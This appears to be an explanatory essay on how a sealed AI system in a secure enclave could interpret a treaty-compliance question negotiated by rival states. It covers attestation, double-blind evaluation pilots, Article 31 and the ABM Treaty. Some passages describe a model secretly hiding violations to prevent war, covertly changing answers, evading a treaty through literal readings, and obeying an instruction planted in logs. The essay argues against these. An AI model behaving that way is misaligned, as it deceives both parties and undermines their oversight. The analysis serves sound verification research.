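# How a sealed AI system can faithfully interpret a question that rival parties have negotiated

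## A sealed AI system that answers one agreed question

A sealed AI system is an AI model that runs in an isolated environment, takes in secret material, keeps no memory of it and releases only an answer of an agreed form. Two parties who distrust each other could use it to establish a fact that only one of them can see. They negotiate the exact wording of a question (the agreed question), and the system examines the secret material to answer it. When the wording is ordinary language, the system must interpret the question before it can answer, and the interpretation can decide the answer. Whether the system will read the question as both sides meant it, and how they could know, is partly a matter of computer security. It is also partly a matter of interpretation, which lawyers and arbitrators have long argued over in disputes about what the parties to a treaty agreed.

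There is no public record of a sealed AI system judging compliance with a treaty. Engineers have built the sealed environment and tried it on other tasks, but using an AI inside it to judge compliance is still a proposal.

The need for a sealed AI system arises when states verify limits on AI development. A state that has signed such a limit wants to know that its rival is complying, but the evidence is in the rival's training logs, code and records of computing use. The rival will not hand these over, because the records that would prove its compliance would also reveal how it builds its best models. The side that wants assurance is the relying party, and the side whose secrets the system examines is the inspected party. Older solutions use either an intermediary both sides trust, which rival states seldom have, or a cryptographic protocol that computes a result without either side revealing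 its data.

### An invented case

Suppose that two invented states, A and B, have a treaty under which each must declare any "training run" above 10²⁶ operations. An operation is a single arithmetic step, and the number of steps is a common measure of how much computing went into a model. B suspects that A has passed the limit without declaring it. A denies this and keeps its logs closed. The logs show four entries:

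| Entry in A's secret logs | Operations |
|---|---|
| Pre-training (the model learns to predict text from a very large collection) | 8.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Reinforcement learning (further training that rewards good outputs) | 1.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Generating synthetic training data (a model writes material for training) | 2.0 × 10²⁵ |
| An abandoned attempt | 1.0 × 10²⁵ |

Suppose also that the logs are genuine and complete, and that B would accept every figure in them if it could see the logs. No entry exceeds 10²⁶ on its own, so whether A owed a declaration depends on which entries belong to one "training run". The treaty sentence doesn't specify this. Each way of settling it is a reading of the question, that is, a definite meaning under which the facts yield one answer.

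### The Trusted Capable Model Environment

Researchers at Google and Google DeepMind set out a general design for sealed systems in January 2025. Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, call it a Trusted Capable Model Environment and explain it with a classic puzzle. Two millionaires want to know which of them is richer, and neither will disclose a fortune. The computer scientist Andrew Yao gave a cryptographic solution in 1982. In the new design they would proceed like this:

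1. They agree on a model, for example Gemma, which Google publishes for anyone to run.
2. They agree on a prompt, which tells the model to say "first" if A is bigger than B and "second" otherwise, with two blanks for the figures.
3. They agree on limits for the input: each figure must be a 32-bit integer.
4. They agree on limits for the output: the environment will release the word "first" or the word "second" and nothing else.
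5. Each millionaire checks that the environment holds exactly these components and sends in a figure.
6. The model runs once, one word comes out, and the environment erases the rest.

Even this toy prompt settles a case that the millionaires may never have discussed. If their fortunes are equal, the answer is "second".

If an input slot accepts only an integer, a party cannot add an instruction to the model along with the data. Limiting the output to a closed list of permitted answers prevents the model from revealing a party's fortune in an explanation, although even a one-word answer tells the other side something about the secret. Shumailov and colleagues propose having a separate program enforce both limits, so that nobody has to rely on the model to follow them.

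They name three properties that the arrangement needs. The first is statelessness, which means the model must be unable to learn from or retain anything it processes. This protects the inspected party, because the model cannot later leak private data. It also prevents the model from treating a party differently because of an earlier session. The second is control of information flow. The routes by which data enter and leave must be explicit and frozen, and every participant must be able to verify that the right model, prompt and limits are in force. The third is a trustworthy and capable model, which can do the task and performs as the parties expect.

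To illustrate these properties, Shumailov and colleagues imagine an open model built directly into a chip. The parties X-ray the chip and compare it with the blueprints. They give it only memory that loses its contents, put it in a Faraday cage (a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals) and let it output a number from 1 to 10. No one has such a device. Shumailov and colleagues say that all three properties are "currently only partially achievable", and that present-day versions would have to rely on secure enclaves, which are protected areas of ordinary processors. In their account, the enclaves on graphics chips such as Nvidia's H100 did not by themselves guarantee confidential memory or statelessness, so operators would have to isolate the machines and switch them off and on between uses.

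Their worked example closest to a treaty has only one inspected party. A regulator wants to know whether a company protects its customers' data, and the company wants to keep its code private. The two approve a prompt that tells the model to output YES only if the company stores private user data in a way that would endanger customers after a break-in. The model gets access to the code and the database and may answer only YES or NO.

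Answering this prompt is already much less straightforward than comparing two integers. A company that encrypts its passwords with an outdated method might think it passes, while the regulator might think it fails, and both could have agreed to the same wording in good faith. Read literally, "only if" also never requires the model to output YES.

### Why nobody can prove the answer correct

The cryptographic alternative, secure multi-party computation, avoids this problem because the parties write out the function exactly before anyone supplies a secret. Shumailov and colleagues give the example of two companies that want to know how many customer age groups they both target. Each company writes its targets as a row of ones and zeros, with one place for each age group, and a circuit counts the places where both rows have a one. One company encrypts the circuit and the other evaluates the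 encrypted version, which produces the count without either company showing its row. In general, parties with secrets x₁, …, xₙ want an output y = F(x₁, …, xₙ), and "correct" means that y is what F gives for those secrets, so anyone who doubts the result can refer to F.

A and B could do the same if they had a formula. A very small circuit can add up chosen entries and compare the total with 10²⁶. But the parties' whole dispute is about which entries to count, and real logs would not be four tidy lines. Someone has to read job records and engineers' notes and decide what each piece of computing was for. That task has no exact definition, which is why the parties need a language model instead of a circuit to attempt it, and why they cannot prove the model's answer correct.

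Shumailov and colleagues' formal description represents the task as a function, F, and requires a model that can compute it. They acknowledge as a limitation that human language "can be highly unstructured and imprecise", and that it may be impossible to map what the parties want onto a mathematical function. They therefore think it is partly inherent that no one can fully prove the design complete (it always confirms what is true) or sound (it never confirms what is false). They describe its guarantees as heuristic and weaker than those of cryptography.

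The concession matters more between rivals than between friends. Suppose state A reads the treaty sentence as function G and state B reads it as function H. If G and H give the same result for A's actual logs, the difference does no harm and may never be noticed. If they give different results, no output can be correct for both states, however capable the model is. The model then cannot have the third property on the list, performing as the parties expect, because the parties expect different things. Shumailov and colleagues suggest in a footnote that consensus on the model, prompt and limits "ensures that all parties have the same expectations about the computation's behavior". That is nearly true of the millionaires, but it is doubtful for two delegations that may have settled on a vague phrase because neither would accept the other's precise one.

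They also ran a small test of whether a model can do the computing at all. They generated a thousand random graphs of 5 to 25 nodes and asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, a fast Google model from 2024, to check whether a proposed colouring in three colours was valid, meaning that no two connected nodes had the same colour. The model gave the right verdict 35% of the time. When it answered YES it was usually right (83% precision), but it recognised only 14% of the valid colourings. It succeeded more often at writing correct code to do the check, and they suggest combining models with conventional computing.

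The scores are weak evidence about models of late 2026, but the test is still instructive. The researchers could count errors because graph colouring has an exact F. Nobody can count errors about "training run" that way until someone has fixed the right answers. Seven specialists wrote the test's prompt, for a mathematically defined problem and with no adversary involved, yet it gives the range of colours as 1 to 3 and then includes an example that uses 0, 1 and 2. A model that applied the stated range strictly would reject a valid colouring for containing a 0. The published figures don't show whether this happened, or how often.

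### What the hardware can prove

A secure enclave addresses a different worry, that the computer's owner might spy on the data or secretly run another program. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, the chip derives a private signing key from them, and the manufacturer publishes certificates that authenticate the matching public key. The chip encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory with a separate temporary key, which it destroys at shutdown.

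As each layer of software loads, the enclave computes a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. The chip signs the fingerprints. Each party compares them with the ones it expects and sends in its secrets only if they all match. This procedure is called remote attestation. To check which software a fingerprint identifies, an outsider must be able to rebuild that software from public source code and get the same fingerprint.

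The parties can also check the question itself. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), which proposes an AI system to help assess grant applications, describes a Microsoft service that runs a language model in an enclave under a public attestation policy. The policy specifies the approved versions of the model, the surrounding software and the system prompt (the model's standing instructions).

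All this depends on trusting the chip. According to Trask and colleagues, the guarantee holds as long as the cloud provider and the hardware manufacturer do not collude against the user. An auditor may readily accept that assumption, but a state may not if both the manufacturer and the cloud provider answer to its rival's government.

Suppose B accepts it anyway and everything works. B then knows that the agreed model received the exact wording of the agreed question, together with the material A supplied, and that nobody tampered with the answer. But B does not know whether the model counted the synthetic data. The question's fingerprint depends only on its characters, not on what the drafters meant. Running the system again does not help, since a model that consistently misreads the question will return the same wrong answer. B cannot ask the model to explain its reading either, because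 the output limit that protects A's secrets also keeps the model from revealing its reasoning. Engineers have made real progress on proving what ran, but better enclaves will not show how the model read the question.

### Trials so far

Two trials, both evaluations of AI models, show the progress. In one, in 2024, the non-profit OpenMined worked with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests AI models. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's own model, and five rows from a public set of biology questions for the institute's confidential data. A researcher wrote the evaluation code using mock versions of both. Anthropic and the institute reviewed and signed the code, the encrypted model and data were loaded into an enclave on an Nvidia H100, the code ran, and the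 enclave shut down.

The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everybody on one call, including 71 seconds for the machines to transfer the assets, compute and return the result. But Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, say the evaluation ran in "under two hours", and neither account explains the difference. They also say the enclave produced certificates proving that it had run only the code both sides approved.

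That is good evidence that an AI system can be sealed, but it is no evidence that a sealed system can judge. GPT-2 was the model being tested, and it answered biology questions. Nobody asked it to decide whether a rule applied to a set of facts.

The second trial protected real secrets. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced it for Google DeepMind on 27 August 2026. Google put Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary model, into an enclave. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), an outside evaluator, supplied test prompts from a reserve that no model had ever processed, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran an evaluation with its own private prompts. Google could not see the prompts, and the evaluators could not see the model. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class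 AI model* presents this as the milestone that the 2024 trial, which used public assets, had not reached.

The technical report by Trask, Messing and their co-authors describes three shortcomings. Google could not strip all its proprietary code out of the model's software in the time available, so AVERI accepted that part of what ran in the enclave would go uninspected. Outsiders could not reproduce the individual builds of the enclave's operating system. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation, so Google was vouching for a test of its own model. Partners can accept such compromises in a pilot, but B could hardly accept them from A.

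Interpretation, the step that matters most for an agreed question, happened outside the enclave. In the main test, AVERI's staff decrypted the model's outputs and decided for themselves which ones were harmful. Trask and colleagues also found that legal agreements and code review were the main bottleneck, while computing was a minor burden. Their partners had no reason to fight over the question's wording.

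### Audits and US-China talks in late 2026

Outside scrutiny of AI developers depends largely on what each developer allows. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that developers and evaluators both have information to protect, and that existing methods protect the evaluators' information poorly. Beers and Toner note that in OpenMined's deployments up to the time they wrote, the model's owner could refuse any question. Developers can also reduce access from one release to the next. Anthropic let the British institute test its Mythos 5 model but kept Mythos 5.1 out of the institute's pre-release testing, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

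The United States and China have not yet agreed on a limit that a sealed system could check. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The consultant Paul Triolo said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the channel would need a threshold for notifying the other side. Its durability would depend on how the two governments protect sensitive information. Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether the text even defines an "incident". In the same article, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

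The November summit changed little. President Trump rejected global regulation of AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). On 20 November he announced that he and President Xi would set up "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what they would contain or when negotiations would start. The two leaders expect to meet again in mid-December.

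The governments have agreed on little so far, and even their September agreement is worded differently in its American and Chinese versions. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com staff, 2026) quotes both. The American version has "Super Intelligence" and a promise of the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese version has "AI" and "in November 2026". An exchange in October would have satisfied only the American version.

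The American account of the November understanding on military AI is similarly loose. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying, in the same sentence, that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes and that it should not be autonomous for "major military actions". A minor operation that a machine launched alone would breach the first condition but not the second.

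## Choosing what the system must be faithful to: the text, the shared intent or neither party

Two parties have to settle what makes a reading of their question correct before they can judge whether a sealed system read it correctly. The system could be faithful to the text, meaning the words of the agreed question as a competent reader would understand them. It could be faithful to the shared intent, or what both parties meant by those words when they agreed to them. It could also be faithful to neither party, but that phrase has several meanings, one of which is unrelated to fidelity.

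The choice can decide the answer in the case of states A and B. In A's logs, pre-training and reinforcement learning add up to 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations, just under the limit of 10²⁶. Adding the synthetic data brings the total to 1.15 × 10²⁶, and adding the abandoned attempt as well brings it to 1.25 × 10²⁶. A owed a declaration if "training run" includes either the synthetic data or the abandoned attempt, but not otherwise.

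### The text

Fidelity to the text means that the right answer is the one a competent reader would reach by applying the words to the facts. The delegations' hopes and their informal remarks to each other do not count.

The argument for being faithful to the text is that the wording is the only thing both parties certainly agreed to. Each delegation had its own expectations, but both signed the same document. The objection is that parties sign a treaty because of what they take its words to mean. If A and B accepted the phrase "training run" but understood it differently, their signatures show only that both found the phrase acceptable.

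Supporters of the text can add that both parties can show it to experts and try it on invented cases before they sign, without opening their archives. Attestation extends that check to the sealed system. But a delegation that sees one reading of a sentence may never suspect there is another.

The argument also depends on the words giving one answer for the facts at hand, which is its weakest point. *Generative Interpretation* (Arbel and Hoffman, 2023), which proposes using language models to read contracts, describes a dispute between policyholders and insurers in New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina. The policies excluded damage from a "flood", and the policyholders argued that the word might not include water let in by human negligence. The trial court consulted four dictionaries and found the word ambiguous. The appeal court consulted four dictionaries, an encyclopedia and two treatises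 and found that it unambiguously meant any inundation, whatever its cause. Louisiana's own courts then held that water from a broken main was not a flood. Critics accused the appeal court of using dictionaries to disguise a preference for business. They could do so because the court had published its reasons, whereas a sealed system that releases one word gives critics much less to examine.

Literal reading also lets a party evade the limit. Suppose A stops a job at 6 × 10²⁵ operations, saves the model, and starts a "new" job of the same size from the saved copy. No run exceeds the limit, but the finished model has been trained with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. *Treaty-Following AI*, a law article about building AI agents that obey treaties, similarly warns that an AI agent may well find ways around a treaty's constraints if the treaty lists them without stating their purpose.

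The text is still useful for ruling out readings. A system that adopts a meaning the words cannot support is rewriting the question rather than interpreting it. But the words often support more than one reading, and the text alone is not enough to choose between them.

### The shared intent

A system that is faithful to shared intent answers according to what both parties meant by a term when they agreed to it. Suppose that when they signed, A would have counted only pre-training and reinforcement learning as part of a training run, while B would have counted everything in the logs. They still have a shared intent about a single pre-training job of 3 × 10²⁶ operations, because both would say it is over the limit. But they have no shared intent about A's actual logs, which total 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations on A's meaning, under the limit, and 1.25 × 10²⁶ on B's, over it.

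The case for being faithful to shared intent is that parties consent to a meaning. *Treaty-Following AI* describes the prevailing view in international law, which is that treaties bind because states consented to them and that an interpreter looks for the parties' common intention. One party's later claim to have meant something else cannot change what both parties meant. The usual objection, that a state could escape any obligation by making such a claim, therefore works against private intent but is much weaker against shared intent.

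A harder objection is that the parties may never have shared a meaning. Negotiators who cannot agree on whether synthetic data counts may settle on a phrase that lets each delegation report success at home. In that case, they share only the decision to leave the point open. If the system picks a reading anyway, it gives one state a concession that the other state's diplomats refused to make. The parties may instead have meant to let whoever later applies the treaty decide the point, but the system would need evidence that both had delegated that authority.

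Arbel and Hoffman treat interpretation as predicting what the parties, when they made the contract, would have said they meant. Asking a model for that prediction makes sense when the contract has a gap (a case neither side foresaw), since two reasonable parties might well have given the same answer. But if they left a term vague on purpose, an accurate prediction would consist of two incompatible answers.

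Even where the parties shared an intent, someone has to prove it, and the evidence is usually one-sided. The records of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited defences against ballistic missiles, are unusually clear about this. *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972) sorts the two delegations' explanations into the three classes of its title. The heads of the delegations initialled the agreed statements. The common understandings record exchanges between the two sides. In January 1972, for instance, the American side asked whether the Soviets agreed that a ban on developing mobile systems ruled out launchers and radars that were not permanently fixed. In April the Soviet delegation answered that there was "a general common understanding on this matter".

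The unilateral statements are all American. One explains in detail when the United States would consider a missile, launcher or radar to have been "tested in an ABM mode", a phrase that parts of the treaty depend on. It is more precise than the exchange about mobile systems but much weaker evidence of shared intent, because no Soviet reply accompanies it. A model that treats detail as evidence of agreement will favour the side with the more detailed records. The danger is greater when only one state opens its archives.

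### How Article 31 combines text and intent

In international law, both the words of a treaty and the intentions of its parties affect how it is interpreted. Under the general rule in Article 31(1) of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an interpreter must read a treaty in good faith, giving its terms their ordinary meaning in their context and "in the light of its object and purpose". Article 31(4) makes an exception, giving a term a special meaning "if it is established that the parties so intended". Other provisions cover the use of related agreements, later practice, negotiating papers and texts in several languages.

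*Treaty-Following AI* notes that these rules count as customary law and so apply even to states that never joined the convention. The United States signed it without ratifying it, but the State Department has repeatedly called it a codification of existing law. This is a large practical advantage for two rivals, because they do not have to invent a theory of meaning and then argue about whose it is.

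Applied to A's logs, the rule might work as follows.

1. Ordinary meaning: an engineer would probably not describe generating data as training, which points to 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations.
2. Context: if another article of the treaty dealt separately with data generation, that would support leaving it out of the run.
3. Object and purpose: suppose the preamble gives the aim as early warning of much more capable models. Synthetic data that went into the model contributed to its capability, so this points to 1.15 × 10²⁶. The abandoned attempt, which produced no model, stays out.
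4. Good faith: A may not cut one job in two in order to stay below the limit.
5. Special meaning: if both delegations had initialled a note excluding data generation, the note would settle the point, and the total would be 9.5 × 10²⁵.

Without the note, ordinary meaning and purpose support opposite readings, and Article 31(1) does not assign them weights, so two honest lawyers could follow every step and still disagree. *Treaty-Following AI* derives the principle of effectiveness from good faith and purpose. The principle favors a reading that gives the treaty its proper effects over one that does not, but it helps only sometimes. A limit that leaves out synthetic data is weaker but still has some effect, so the principle may not rule out that reading.

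The Vienna rules are defaults, and states may agree to replace them with special rules of interpretation. A and B could instruct the system to put ordinary meaning above purpose when the two conflict, or the reverse. Such a rule is easier to negotiate before anyone knows whose logs the system will read first.

Article 31(4) also sensibly puts the burden of proof on whoever claims a special meaning. They have to show that "the parties", in the plural, intended it, so A's confidential instructions to its own delegation would not be enough.

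If good faith is a state of mind, a machine may not be capable of it. *Treaty-Following AI* accepts that this could complicate a model's use of the rule but denies that it disqualifies the model as an interpreter, since the convention does not specify who may interpret. A and B can largely avoid the question. They need the model to act in good faith, for example by refusing to reward the split job, and they can test that on invented cases without settling what goes on inside the model.

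Of the targets considered so far, the Article 31 rule is the best default. It keeps the system to the text but lets it use intent when both sides' intent can be proved. The system must still recognise cases that neither the text nor evidence of intent can settle.

### What "neither party" can mean

Diplomats who say the system should serve neither party may mean that it should be impartial between them, that it should be faithful to the job they jointly gave it, or, more ambitiously, that it should aim for whatever outcome it judges best.

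A simple test of impartiality is to swap the names of the states, leave everything else the same, and see whether the answer changes. If it does, the system is partial. Each state has reason to insist on impartiality, since neither would accept a judge that favours its rival. But a coin toss also passes the test, as does a system that always takes the strictest reading available. Impartiality limits how the system interprets the question but does not specify what the interpretation should be faithful to. It also does not guarantee equal burdens. If A relies on synthetic data much more than B does, a reading that counts synthetic data will hurt A more, however evenly the system applies it.

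Loyalty to the commission means that the system follows the instructions A and B issued together and ignores any that one of them issues alone. The commission would include the agreed question, the interpretive rules and the list of permitted answers. The argument for this approach is that only joint instructions have both states' authority. The objection is that the commission is also made of words, so it needs interpreting too. But it can be short and procedural ("follow ordinary meaning", "the inspected party need not prove its innocence"), and rivals may find it easier to agree on procedure than on what counts as a training run. In practice, they need no further rules once they agree on what the existing ones mean.

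A model that aims at a good outcome can end up answering a question that neither party asked. Suppose it concludes from A's logs that A broke the limit, but answers that A complied because it predicts that B would otherwise respond with force. It may have prevented a war, but it has decided what B ought to believe instead of reporting whether A complied.

Hiding violations to keep the peace would make every later answer less informative. Suppose B thinks there is a 20% chance that A exceeded the limit. If the system is accurate and faithful, an answer of "not exceeded" reduces that chance to zero. If B knows that the system hides half of all violations, the same answer leaves a chance of 0.10 / (0.80 + 0.10), or about 11%. If it hides all of them, the chance stays at 20%. This also hurts A when it has complied, because a "not exceeded" answer reassures B less, or not at all. The model would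 also be poorly placed to predict what B's government will do, because it is sealed in with training logs and has little information about that government.

There is still a serious argument for letting the system withhold some truthful answers. The parties care more about avoiding war than about any single answer, and they cannot foresee every crisis in which the system might have to report. If they had considered a crisis in which a truthful answer would start a war, both would have told the system to withhold it, so withholding it is what they would have wanted. Lawyers use similar reasoning to fill gaps in contracts.

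Each step of this argument can be countered. B may want to learn of a violation because not knowing would leave it exposed. Officials outside the sealed environment can decide what to do with an answer, and they have more information about the crisis than the model does. If both states really would authorise the system to stay silent, they can write that authority into the commission.

If the system withholds an answer only when A has broken the limit and tensions are high, B can infer the violation from the silence. The decision to stay silent must therefore come before the system opens the secret material, and must rest on facts that both states can see. Shumailov and colleagues suggest a design that would allow this, in which the trusted party could have limited authority over which queries to run, balanced against the parties' need for transparency. The system can also consider the wish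 to avoid war under Article 31(1) if the parties named it as a purpose of their treaty. It is then applying their aim, within the words they chose, rather than its own view.

### The best reading and a merely defensible one

A government's lawyers usually look for a reading that they can defend and that suits their client, rather than the one a neutral judge would choose. *Treaty-Following AI* contrasts the "best" interpretation with a "defensible" but partial one, and considers which of them a state's AI agents should adopt. The best interpretation would make the treaty more stable, because all sides' agents would behave alike. But states probably would not deploy agents that gave no weight to their interests. The agents' readings may therefore differ somewhat, and the parties might tolerate small differences as a normal part of dealing with each other.

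That tolerance makes sense for the agents the article describes. Each works for one state and interprets the treaty to restrain its own conduct. Its reading is an internal compliance check and does not bind anyone else. If A's agent reads a clause a little generously, B can object, and B's agent can keep reading it strictly.

A sealed system's answer on whether A exceeded the limit is meant to count for both states, so it must rest on a single reading. If a reading only had to be defensible, 9.5 × 10²⁵ and 1.15 × 10²⁶ would both pass, and the outcome would depend on which state's reading the model adopted. The system therefore needs to find the best reading. It also needs a way to recognise that there may not be one, since *Treaty-Following AI* acknowledges that the law on a point can be truly indeterminate as well as hard to discern.

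### The ABM Treaty and "other physical principles"

We can test all these targets on a later dispute over the ABM Treaty. In the 1980s, President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative was exploring new kinds of missile defence, some of them in space. This raised the question of whether the treaty allowed a party to develop and test, say, a laser weapon in orbit.

Three provisions bear on the answer. Article II of the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) defines an ABM system as one "to counter strategic ballistic missiles", "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. In Article V each party undertakes not to develop, test or deploy ABM systems or components based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land platforms. Under Agreed Statement D, in the *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements*, specific limits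 on any later systems "based on other physical principles" would be subject to discussion and agreement.

On the restrictive reading, "currently" shows that the list in Article II was a snapshot. A laser that counters missiles is an ABM system, so Article V forbids testing one in space. On the permissive reading, the definition covers only the kinds of hardware on the list. New technology falls under Agreed Statement D alone, which limits deployment and leaves development and testing free. (Most accounts call these the "narrow" and "broad" readings, but officials sometimes used "broader" for the restrictive one.)

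On 6 October 1985 the national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, announced the permissive reading of the ABM Treaty on television and called the treaty's terms "very explicit". According to Harbour, in *The ABM Treaty, New Technology and the Strategic Defense Initiative*, the public record does not show whether he had cleared the announcement with the President. A day later Paul Nitze, the administration's special adviser on arms control, sent McFarlane a secret paper, *Memorandum From the Special Advisor to the President and Secretary of State*, which called the legal issue "ambiguous". Nitze knew that there were two readings and was looking for a defensible one. He asked which interpretation "it would be wise for the US, at this time, to adopt".

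*ABM Treaty Interpretation* (1987) makes the best textual argument for the permissive side, which is that if Article II already covered future technology, Agreed Statement D would add nothing to the existing limits on deployment. It also points out that Article V's ban on rapid reloading mentions launchers but not lasers that can fire continuously. The wording is still inconclusive, because Agreed Statement D opens with its purpose, to ensure that the parties fulfil their existing duty not to deploy ABM systems, which suggests that the duty already covered new kinds of system.

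Both camps also appealed to the negotiations. Nitze said that the United States had wanted strict controls on futuristic systems, and that the Soviet Union had resisted and only reluctantly accepted a limit on deploying them. In a document published by the State Department, an American negotiator similarly recalled that the United States tried to ban devices that could substitute for the listed components, failed, and accepted Agreed Statement D as "a compromise to fill this hole". On the other side, the Los Angeles Times' *The Reykjavik Summit* reported that Gerard Smith, who had led the American delegation, complained that the permissive reading would gut the treaty.

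By then the two governments had reversed their positions. The Soviets, who had resisted the controls in 1972, called the American programme a violation. In the State Department's *Editorial Note* on later talks, an American official describes the Soviet view that Agreed Statement D prohibits deployment and cannot authorise anyone to create such systems. Both these descriptions of what Moscow meant come from American officials, so the evidence is one-sided, as one would expect.

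The targets then give different answers to the question about the laser:

| Target | May a party test the laser in orbit? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Text alone | Unclear | The wording supports two readings |
| Shared intent in 1972 | Probably no answer | The parties agreed to limit deployment, but the evidence of agreement on testing conflicts |
| Article 31(1) | Probably not | The preamble treats limits on missile defence as a way to curb the arms race |
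| The model's own view of a good outcome | Either | It depends on whether the model thinks missile defences make war more likely |

The third answer is a judgement that lawyers could dispute, but the National Security Archive's *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* also describes the treaty as banning futuristic systems such as lasers, except for research and development on land-based ones.

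Impartiality also prevents a system from switching interpretive methods to favour one party, a benefit the table leaves out. The United States was at the same time accusing the Soviet Union of violating the treaty with a large radar at Krasnoyarsk. Agreed Statement F exempted radars for tracking objects in space, without qualification, and the Soviets relied on that sentence alone. The American accusation depended on reading it in the light of the whole treaty. Nitze warned that the United States might not gain from a method that isolated single sentences. That method gave both the American laser and the Soviet radar a good defence, but both were hard to defend when the treaty was read as a whole. An impartial system could have used either method, but it would have had to use the same one for the laser and the radar. Parties can get much of this protection by fixing the interpretive rule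 before they know which disputes will arise.

Washington eventually promised to follow the restrictive reading in practice while maintaining that the permissive one was correct. In the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Nitze and John Rhinelander, who had negotiated the treaty 15 years earlier, agreed that the real issue was what counted as a "component". Nitze had discussed with Velikhov, a Soviet counterpart, a list of technologies with a numerical threshold for each, like the one the treaty already had for radars. Such a list would have been a new agreement, because no interpreter, human or machine, could have derived those numbers from the 1972 text.

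### Whose instructions count when both rivals are users

Suppose A and B settle on a target and then choose a commercial model built by a company in A's territory. The company has already trained the model to give some people's instructions more weight than others'.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), written to guide the training of its Claude models, uses the word "principals" for those Claude takes instructions from. They are Anthropic, operators (who build products on the model) and users, with trust declining roughly in that order. When Claude negotiates or translates for someone, the person on the other side is not a principal, so Claude should be honest and considerate towards that person without representing their interests. This is reasonable for an advocate but would be disastrous in a judge, so B must make sure that the model does not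 treat A as its client and B as the other side.

Making both states users creates a different problem. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command that runs from OpenAI through developers to users and resolves conflicts in favour of the "letter and spirit" of the higher instruction. That ranking can't settle a conflict between two rival users, because they are on the same level. According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version, explicit instructions on the same level beat implicit ones, and later instructions beat earlier ones. This is sensible when one user changes her mind, but between A and B it would favour whoever spoke last.

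A better arrangement would give the joint commission the role of operator or developer and make neither state a user. The model would treat anything A or B submitted separately as material to examine. Both companies' schemes give the operator or developer more authority than the user, and Anthropic wants Claude to treat instructions inside documents as information rather than commands. A sentence in A's logs telling the model to find A compliant should then have no authority, though testing would have to show whether a given model reliably ignores it.

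Anthropic wants Claude to look for the most plausible interpretation of what its principals want and to ask for clarification when that is genuinely ambiguous. A sealed system cannot ask, because its question might reveal what it found in the logs, so the commission has to tell it how to handle ambiguity.

The company also remains the highest authority over the model. Sealing the environment stops the company from sending new instructions, but its training is already in the model. Anthropic ranks safety and ethics above helpfulness and wants Claude to feel free to refuse requests it thinks are wrong, and the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* exempts the model from obeying certain categories of instruction. So a commercial model may already have some concern for outcomes, whether or not A and B asked for it. Anthropic's document covers only its general-access models, and a specialised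 one could follow different rules. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests that treaty parties publish the system prompt and the full specification. B could then read what the company intended, but would still have to test the model for bias towards A. B should also insist that a model that objects to the task refuse openly instead of changing its answer.

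## Turning a treaty term into a question

Even after A and B have adopted the Article 31 rule and given their joint commission sole authority over the system, they still need a question to ask it. Their treaty requires governments to declare any training run above 10²⁶ operations, and the drafters have to turn that requirement into a question the sealed system can answer from a set of logs. If they write it carefully, they can settle many disputes about meaning before anyone opens the logs.

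### From the clause to the question

There is no standard procedure for this, but ordinary legal analysis suggests six steps.

1. Isolate the obligation. "Did A breach the treaty?" is too broad, because a breach may also depend on excuses, deadlines and other articles. "Did A carry out a training run above 10²⁶ operations?" covers the one fact that B cannot see. A has declared no runs; if it had, the question would have to exclude them by name.
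2. List the elements. Someone for whom A is responsible must have done the work, the work must be a training run, the run must have used more than 10²⁶ operations, and it must fall within the life of the treaty. The answer is yes only if all of these hold, so a single doubtful element can decide it.
3. Define each term, including those that look technical. An operation on 32-bit numbers does more work than one on 8-bit numbers, and the parties may or may not want to count them alike.
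4. Fix the period and the place. If the question covers operations performed in 2027, A can start a run in November and finish it in February, staying under the limit in both years. If it covers only computers on A's territory, a company from A can rent chips abroad.
5. State the interpretive rule, which tells the system how to choose when two readings survive the definitions.
6. Decide which elements the system measures and which it judges.

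An element is measured if any two competent people with the same records and the same method would get the same result. It is judged if someone has to decide whether a word fits the facts. For A's logs, the division might look like this:

| Element | Measured or judged | How the system settles it |
|---|---|---|
| A is responsible for the job | Judged, unless the parties list the companies in advance | Reads contracts and ownership records |
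| The job falls in the period | Measured | Reads the dates in the logs |
| The job belongs to the training run | Judged | Reads job records and engineers' notes |
| The number of operations | Measured | Adds up the entries |
| The total is above the limit | Measured | Compares two numbers |

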